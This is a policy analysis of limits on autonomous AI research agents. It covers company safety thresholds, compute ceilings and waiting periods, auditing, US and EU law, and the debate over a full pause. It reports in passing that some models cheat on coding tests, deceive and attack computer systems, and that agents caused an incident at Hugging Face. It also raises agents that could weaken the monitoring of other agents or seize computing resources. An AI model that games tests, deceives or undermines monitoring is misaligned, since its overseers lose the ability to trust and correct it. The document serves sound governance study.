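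Anthropic's threshold also measures how fast research progresses rather than who controls the research. In July the company clarified that steady progress would not count, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. Agents could therefore take over most of the research without triggering the threshold, as long as other sources of progress were declining.

A cap meant to preserve human control needs a different trigger. Pistillo and colleagues suggest measuring the time from an agent's action until people have dealt with any problem it caused. This took about two hours and 48 minutes in the incident OpenAI disclosed in September. They would treat a sharp increase as a warning to governments. A company could use the same measure to decide when to stop new agents from starting until its reviewers caught up.

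### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The table compares Anthropic's threshold with those in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025).

| Company and level | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all research staff, or AI doubles the rate of progress | Logging, security research, alignment tests, outside review of risk reports |
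| OpenAI, "High" | A model helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Stronger security, and a safety review of large-scale internal deployment |
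| Google DeepMind, automation | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | The same review, with tighter security |

None of these thresholds triggers a cap on the number of agents or a rule about what they may do. OpenAI's higher level would trigger something closer to a full pause at one company. Google DeepMind's review is the closest to an autonomy cap, because it could keep a model out of large-scale internal use, but it has not been triggered yet. FutureSearch reports that Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both levels as not reached.

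Company thresholds can interrupt work. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model after it crossed a "critical" threshold. That threshold concerned cybersecurity, so the pause is weak evidence of how OpenAI would respond to a model that was merely very good at AI research.

### Where capabilities research begins

Waiting periods and ceilings on research compute exempt safety work, so someone has to decide which projects qualify. One test is the project's purpose and another is its effect, and the two often give different results.

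| Project | Judged by purpose | Judged by effect |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model not to cheat on coding tests | Safety | Capabilities |
| Deliberately training a misaligned model to see whether tests catch it | Safety | Safety |
| Removing weapons information from pretraining text | Safety | Safety |
| Finding out why a model loses track during long tasks | Depends who asks | Capabilities |
| Building an automated alignment researcher | Safety | Capabilities |

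Dean and Larsen prefer to judge research by its effect, but this test has a drawback. A model that cheats on coding tests writes programs that pass the checks but don't work. Training it to stop makes it both more honest and a better programmer. If this training counts as capabilities research, a company near its ceiling will do less of it, and the next model may cheat more.

A definition based on the research's purpose is easier to abuse. An alignment team might study long tasks because an agent that forgets its instructions is dangerous, while a product team might run identical experiments because customers complain, and the two teams would label the work differently.

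The automated alignment researcher is the hardest case. It has to design experiments, debug training code and judge which results will hold up, and an agent that can do this for alignment can do it for almost any other research. A company could let only its alignment team use the agent, but this restriction would be a permission setting, which the company could change in an afternoon.

A compromise is to divide a project at the point where its results enter a model that the company plans to use. Researchers could test ten ways to stop a model from cheating, using throwaway models, and this would all count as safety work. Using the best method in the next production model would count as capabilities work unless an outside reviewer agreed that the safety benefit justified an exception. The reviewer would then judge one finished method, which is easier than judging the intentions behind ten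 experiments. However, the researchers would keep what they learned from the experiments, and no rule can stop them from using that knowledge elsewhere.

The effect of mislabeling a safety project as capabilities research depends on the cap. Under a ceiling on compute, the project has to compete for chips. Under a waiting period, it can't use the new model until the period ends. Mislabeling has no effect under a launch ban or an approval rule that covers all work, because a person has to agree whatever the label.

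### Limits that tighten as agents gain autonomy

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research propose two measures that could support a more gradual rule. The first is the automation level of each research task, from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). Level 3 is "AI collaborates" and level 4 is "AI leads", categories Anthropic already uses to report its work. The second measure is what agents may do without human approval, including how much compute they can use for experiments and whether they can access training runs and the tests used to evaluate models.

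Either measure alone can mislead. An agent that makes code run faster on AI chips may be highly autonomous but can affect only efficiency. An agent that designs new kinds of models and also works on their alignment could influence both how the next model learns and how people test it. Permissions should count for groups as well as individual agents, since ten agents that can coordinate can pool their compute.

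Apollo Research wants companies to disclose these measures and doesn't propose limits based on them. But a regulator could combine them, as in this example with invented numbers:

| How a line of research runs | Compute agents may use without approval each week |
|---|---|
| Agents do large parts of the work, people make the decisions | 10,000 chip-hours |
| Agents lead some of the tasks | 1,000 chip-hours |
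| Agents lead every task | 100 chip-hours |
| No human involvement | None |

A rule like this would have to apply to each line of research separately. Suppose a company has 100 lines of research with ten tasks in each, and agents lead 26% of the tasks, the share that Anthropic reported for August. Agents might lead two or three tasks in every line, or all ten tasks in 26 lines and none in the rest. The company-wide figure would be the same in both cases, so it couldn't be used to tell whether agents already led every task in some lines. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to flag those lines for this reason.

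A company could evade the stricter rows by giving a person one trivial task in each line. Auditors would need to check how often that person changed anything, and could plant flawed proposals to see whether the person noticed them.

Some people would prefer a hard limit on how much agency any AI system may have. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the risks to people grow as people give AI systems more control. The highest level on their scale of autonomy is a system that writes and runs its own code. Research agents do this routinely, so a ban at that level would prohibit nearly all of them. A narrower hard limit could forbid particular decisions, such as weakening the monitoring of other agents. Pistillo and colleagues point out that Epoch AI's list of research tasks, the most obvious basis for such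 a rule, doesn't include that decision.

Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, examines how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. A configuration is probably a better basis for a limit than a model, because one team might use a model to fix bugs while another uses the same model to design its successor.

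### What auditors and embedded evaluators can see

Even a simple waiting period requires audited records of compute, and the auditor needs to know that the records cover every chip. Suppose a company has 500,000 chips, which supply 12 million chip-hours a day. If its records account for 98% of those hours, the missing 2% could be 10,000 chips running the forbidden model around the clock. The auditor therefore has to start from the total number of chips, estimated from purchase records or electricity use, and can't rely only on the jobs the company chose to log.

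The logs Anthropic plans to keep now that it has met its threshold could supply much of this. But the outside checks in Anthropic's policy have other aims. About once a year, a third party reviews whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether the results were safe. Outside experts also review some risk reports, but the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the trust that oversees the company have to approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on comparing the risks with those from other developers.

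How much an outside reviewer can discover depends on the terms of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, using only the internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Reviewers who see only the report can find weak arguments in it but can't discover experiments it leaves out.

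METR had much more access for its assessment of acceleration. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. In October, Anthropic went further and announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

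Embedded evaluators may be better suited to checking an autonomy cap than to measuring acceleration, because the evidence for acceleration includes methods and forecasts that would help competitors. The number of agents a company runs is much less sensitive, and an evaluator could publish only whether the company complied with the cap. But the evaluator would need access to the scheduler, the agents' permissions and the inventory of chips, and a guarantee that the company couldn't withdraw an awkward question. The guarantee matters because companies can drop planned checks, as Anthropic did with METR's check on safety compute.

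### What the law requires

Nobody has settled whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal deployment. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) sets out the arguments on both sides. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service in the EU, including for their own use there, and it can apply when people in the EU use a system's output. But it exempts systems and models that exist solely for scientific research and development, as well as research and testing before a product reaches the market.

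A company would struggle to claim these exemptions for its research agents if it sells the same model to customers, because it would have to argue that research is the model's sole purpose. The Act's code of practice also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and companies that sign the code promise to send safety reports to the EU's AI Office. If the Act covers internal deployment, the European Commission could ask a company to reduce a serious systemic risk. A cap on agents might conceivably be one way to do so, though that would be a novel and contestable use of the Commission's powers.

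California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the "internal use" of their frontier models, and to regularly send the state a summary of any such assessments. The law doesn't limit what agents may do, but it requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. If a company wrote an autonomy cap into that framework, the state's attorney general could enforce it.

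This route has some large gaps. A company can avoid the obligation by leaving the cap out of its framework, or remove the cap later by publishing a new framework with a justification. Anthropic notes that it handles legal requirements in separate compliance documents, so breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy wouldn't automatically break the law. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and according to Kaplan's December post for Anthropic, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that. The duty to assess internal use may therefore not cover every model that agents run on, although Anthropic's most capable models may well exceed the threshold.

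The penalty is also small. From July to September 2026, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion, or $1 million about every 13 minutes. A penalty in compute would be harder to treat as a business expense. For example, a company that exceeded its ceiling by 100,000 chip-hours could lose 200,000 chip-hours from its next allowance.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's new law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). None of these duties creates a cap,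 though the audits could eventually help to verify one.

Congress is considering bills that would give the federal government more direct powers. Pistillo and colleagues describe two that include emergency authority. The FRONTIER Act would give that authority to the Secretary of Commerce and require companies to have safety frameworks. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would give it to the Secretary of Homeland Security. An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would have the Department of Energy develop plans for containing dangerous systems.

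An emergency order might shut down a company's agents during an incident, but it wouldn't set a standing limit on how many could run or what they could do. Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days would be such a limit, but it is still only a proposal. Pistillo and colleagues find that existing and proposed laws largely don't require companies to give specific information about how much research they have handed over to agents. A cabinet secretary could therefore gain the power to stop research agents without knowing which decisions the agents were making. Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

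## The argument for a full pause instead

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan reported that over 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed by the next day (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in case that becomes necessary. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

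*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) points out that the letter's signatories, who eventually numbered more than 1,300, left the mechanisms undefined. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. OpenAI put the need for pacing "at some point in the future", in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, while Anthropic wanted a verifiable mechanism as soon as possible.

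People who wanted to slow AI down could easily agree on a vague request, but by December they were openly divided over whether partial limits, such as autonomy caps, were enough.

### Pausing first and negotiating afterwards

The AI Futures Project thinks they aren't. Replying to Amodei on 1 December, Lifland argued that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. He doesn't believe anyone is just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up safety research. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so the US probably can't get the time it needs without an international agreement.

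The group would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the US is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, US companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing to China. Meanwhile, the US would look for ways to slow China down. This proposal is more limited than a ban on advanced AI, and it already accounts for the usual objection that China won't stop.

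A full pause is also easier to administer than most autonomy caps. In August the AI Futures Project suggested that companies could be required to spend all their compute on running models for outside customers. Under that rule, an auditor wouldn't have to decide whether a job was safety research or whether a model was new enough to need a waiting period. Taken literally, though, the rule would also leave no compute for safety research. The group describes this kind of pause as a stopgap until the government has rules that allow training to resume.

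The weakest part of the plan is the estimate of "many years", which is a judgement about how hard an unsolved problem will be. It may well be right, but Amodei's judgement is very different.

### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes it is possible to build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that.

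Amodei (2026), whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. But he also argues that companies must slow down, because AI has been speeding up AI research since about the summer and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

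Under Amodei's three-step plan, companies would admit embedded evaluators, democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and those countries would then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Lifland objects that Amodei's November essay barely mentions international coordination and seems to imply that a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small. Both men eventually want a deal with China, but they disagree about how much safety the US can achieve without one, and therefore about whether to stop before reaching one.

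Leicht doesn't want a full pause either, and thinks that halting progress and resuming later from a worse position would be a blunder. Pacing would instead let society choose the speed, going faster when its defences are good and slower when they aren't. Leicht wants to combine three methods in sequence: input limits, safety gates (standards a company must meet before going further) and speed limits (caps on progress itself). These caps are stricter than Amodei's "speed limit", which only delays the use of each new model.

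Leicht also warns that if nobody prepares, politicians frightened by the speed of progress will ask for a clever way to slow it down. If none exists, they will shut down a lab or two, ban new models, or order companies to put all their compute into serving customers. The AI Futures Project offers that last measure as a stopgap and considers its simplicity an advantage, while Leicht sees it as what a government does when it has no better ideas. They disagree less about what the measure would do than about whether the danger is close enough to accept something so crude.

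### Opposition to any slowdown

Some people, including Jeremy Howard, reject all of this. Howard, whose June thread Willison quoted, would rather open up recursive self-improvement and "democratize it as much as possible", because he fears one company getting far ahead of the rest. On this view, a slowdown run by the leading companies, or by a government that works closely with them, could make the imbalance permanent.

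It's a serious worry, and some supporters of restraint share it. But spreading the ability to build frontier AI would also make development much harder to stop if that proved necessary. If ten developers each had an independent 90% chance of respecting a limit, the chance that all ten did would be only about 35%.

The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, objects to a pause because of competition with China. "We can't pause," he said on 8 September, "because the Chinese won't pause." At the same event, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026), he said that if China pulled away from the US on AI, "nothing else would matter". This is a strong argument against the US stopping alone for years, but a weaker one against a 14-day wait. It also depends on the prediction that China won't pause, and the US can influence whether it does.

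### What a modest delay is worth

Amodei says he saw little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. Studying AI's dangers on that year's models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two would be very valuable now, because today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, and researchers can learn a great deal from them.

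Delay also has drawbacks, and Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, suggests a way to weigh them against the benefits. (Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here only for himself.) About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. On the generous assumption that safe superintelligence would eliminate both, a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe by 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight one gives to future generations.

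By the same arithmetic, the 126-day delay that Gould and Bostock forecast from a 60-day waiting period would have to cut the risk by about 0.26 percentage points to make up for the deaths. If the risk is anywhere near 10%, a few months of competent safety work could plausibly achieve that. So a modest delay can be well worth it even though most of the risk remains. The AI Futures Project could accept this and still consider the remaining 9.7% risk intolerable.

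Carlsmith's comparison depends on how fast the risk falls during the delay, so it also counts against pausing until the risk is almost zero. He cites an analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considered only the interests of people alive today and found that they justified a slowdown of a few years at most. Carlsmith gives more weight to future generations and would accept a longer slowdown. But he criticises advocates who demand something like a formal proof of safety before development resumes, because the world still faces other dangers while it waits.

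A delay reduces the risk only if someone uses the extra time. Carlsmith's main hope is automated alignment research, since human alignment researchers are scarce and slow. A ceiling on all agents would slow that research too. A full pause on capabilities research could leave the safety agents running, but it would require the same difficult distinction between safety and capabilities research as the partial limits do.

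Carlsmith describes a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known advocates of a ban, to use the time to enhance human intelligence until people are clever enough to solve alignment. He expects most versions of this to take more than a decade, because scientists have to develop the biology before the enhanced people can start on the alignment research. Autonomy caps are close to useless for anyone who shares this plan, but the few months they might gain could matter a lot to someone who thinks today's agents can do much of the alignment research under supervision.

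Four months is enough time for some smaller but useful jobs, such as fixing known security flaws or testing how agents behave in groups. It is probably not enough to pass a major law, and Leicht points out that legislating gets difficult once a bill takes longer to pass than a generation of models lasts.

### Whether slowing down gives China the lead

Carlsmith distinguishes between "burning a lead", in which a developer slows down but stays in front, and "dropping out of the race", in which it accepts falling behind. A company a few months ahead of its rivals can wait 14 days and keep its lead. If it paused for several years, it would fall behind, and the other companies would continue to pose the same danger. National rules solve this problem for companies in the same country, and Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about them, but international competition is harder to address.

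In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the US has room to slow its research. Parrack estimates that the US is only a few months ahead of China in research but has about nine times as much AI compute. A leading US company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. From this, Parrack estimates that the US company would do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. This is roughly the square root of 3.5, so it agrees with the rule in Gan's model that halving research compute slows research by 29%.

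Suppose a US company and a Chinese company both normally spend 64% of their compute on capabilities research, the starting point in Dean and Larsen's example. If only the US company had to keep to the 15% ceiling they propose, its research would go about 9% more slowly than the Chinese company's. The US would lose its advantage in speed, but it wouldn't fall behind quickly. A unilateral full pause would reduce its research speed to zero.

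Parrack adds that the US could run AI workers and defend against attacks with the compute it saved. If China put half its compute into research and the US only matched that amount, the US would have about 17 times as much compute as China left for everything else. This assumes that the US as a whole matches China's research compute once. If four US companies each matched it, the ratio would still be 14.

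Companies might not lose much time by slowing down. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and that the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. A steadier pace could avoid some of these setbacks. It would also give companies time to protect their models from theft, which could erase a lead of a few months overnight. The AI Futures Project also argues that if US models improve more slowly, Chinese companies have less to steal and weaker models to copy by distillation (training a model on another model's answers).

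Parrack considers three objections. China might pool its compute when US companies can't. Export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced chips, might fail while the US is moving slowly. Or the US might lose its lead by accident.

Pooling compute and smuggling chips have the same effect in the calculation. If either doubled the Chinese project's compute, the US company under the 15% ceiling would go 36% more slowly than its rival instead of 9%. A government could respond by raising the ceiling, since the company would still have its chips, but only if it noticed the change in time, which is hard when the most capable models on both sides are internal. The case that the US can slow down without falling far behind therefore depends on good intelligence about Chinese compute and on a ceiling that can be adjusted. It supports adjustable limits much better than it supports a long pause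 by the US alone.

Anthropic thinks that stopping large-scale distillation and evasion of the export controls could secure a US lead of 12 to 24 months. That would be enough for the extra year or two that Amodei wants, but the AI Futures Project wants more time than that.

It is also unclear how hard China is racing. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of accepting models a year or two behind the best American ones and trying to win on applications, such as robots and drones. If that is right, a rule that moves US compute from research to customers would strengthen the US where China is competing hardest. But China could change its strategy if it saw the US stop.

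### Whether rivals would slow down too

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the common description of AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma. In such a dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did.

Carlsmith thinks AI may be more like a stag hunt, a game in which each side wants to cooperate if it expects the other to. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if a country races and builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival builds it first, and 10% if both go slowly.

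In an invented example, each of two rival countries values extinction at 0, a world led by itself at 100, a world led by its rival at 50, and a world in which neither dominates at 75. Each country in this example is equally likely to win if both race.

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Own country goes slowly | 67.5 | 20 |
| Own country races | 50 | 35 |

Each country does better by matching its rival, whether the rival races or goes slowly. With these numbers, a country should slow down if it thinks there is at least a 46% chance that its rival will too. Bessent in effect argues as if that chance were zero. If both governments reason this way, both will race, which will make the assumption true.

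This gives a precise meaning to the AI Futures Project's hope that a US pause would signal seriousness. A visible sacrifice should make China more confident that the US will go slowly. But if China races anyway, the US gets 20 instead of 35. A compute ceiling that outsiders can check sends a weaker signal, but the US loses much less if China ignores it.

Carlsmith warns that the payoffs change if one side doesn't believe in the danger. A government that saw no risk of extinction would get 100 from racing alone and 75 from mutual restraint, so it would race even if its rival stopped. Beijing's beliefs therefore matter a great deal. The Center for American Progress notes that President Xi Jinping has called for AI to stay under human control. It also argues that the Communist Party has a selfish reason to care, since an uncontrolled AI could threaten its rule.

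There has been a little progress. In September, the two presidents agreed on a system for alerting each other to AI incidents, though Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the next round of talks, in November, to cover how each side tests advanced models before release. None of this limits research, but it creates a channel the two governments could use to discuss limits.

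Even a signed agreement would probably not hold for decades. Better methods are far easier to hide from inspectors than data centres are. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with 10% of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. A pause would slow the discovery of new methods by leaving most researchers with less compute for experiments, but AI agents could speed it up. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could prevent the most dangerous systems for at least a few years.

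Ending a pause is also difficult. Carlsmith calls stopping development "red-lighting" and approving the next step "green-lighting". Within one country, companies can show a regulator confidential evidence that a new model is safe. An international regulator would employ people from rival countries, and each government would fear that its secrets would leak to a rival's hidden projects. A pause with no plan for green-lighting only postpones this problem until someone wants to resume.

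Carlsmith worries most about concentration of power. Detecting secret research all over the world would require frightening powers of surveillance, and a single international project would give very few people control of the most capable AI. Autonomy caps inside existing companies avoid most of this risk, because a regulator can restrict a company's agents without controlling any AI itself.

### Whether partial limits lead to a pause or replace one

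Lifland, who wants a pause, still welcomes Anthropic's 14-day wait, partly because it lets people practise a method of pacing. Compute records, embedded evaluators and separate permissions for agents also give people practice. An auditor who can verify that a company uses 15% of its compute for capabilities research can also verify that it uses none. Mowshowitz argued in July that without such groundwork, governments will be unable to coordinate when they need to, or will have to use much worse methods.

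Researchers at the think tank IFP want the US to use its talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement, so that the option exists even if nobody takes it. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* presents their proposals and says it is unclear how much automated research will speed up AI or how severe the risks will be. The researchers still support some preparation, in part because a political backlash could produce badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on data centres.

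Partial limits could also make a pause less likely. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, sees this danger in rules that let a company deploy a model once it has argued convincingly that the model is safe. Nobody yet knows how to make that argument for a dangerously capable model, and the pressure to approve will be strong, so Westover expects companies to carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". The warning applies just as well to an approval rule under which people accept thousands of experiments a day. Compute ceilings depend less on judgement, which is partly why Westover's colleagues at the AI Futures Project prefer them.

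Leicht offers another reason to expect this, though as an argument for pacing. A moderate slowdown might keep the industry from moving so fast that the government takes control of it, so even people who want rapid progress could support one. That should alarm anyone who thinks only a full pause is safe, since the slowdown would work by removing the pressure for stronger measures.

The evidence from 2026 is thin, but it suggests that partial steps lead to further ones. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and by the end of November he had added the waiting period and the delayed training run. However, he had already planned to go step by step, and he still rejects a pause. OpenAI halted training after dangerous incidents, and no earlier cap contributed to those halts. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training after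 the July incidents and largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards.

If a law only imposes a 60-day wait, politicians can pass it and stop considering the issue. If it also requires companies to publish how fast their research is going, and tightens the limit when progress exceeds a stated rate, each report reopens the question of whether the limit is enough. Such a law could also state in advance what evidence would justify a full pause. Amodei has accepted the principle by saying that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely, but he hasn't said what evidence would change his mind.
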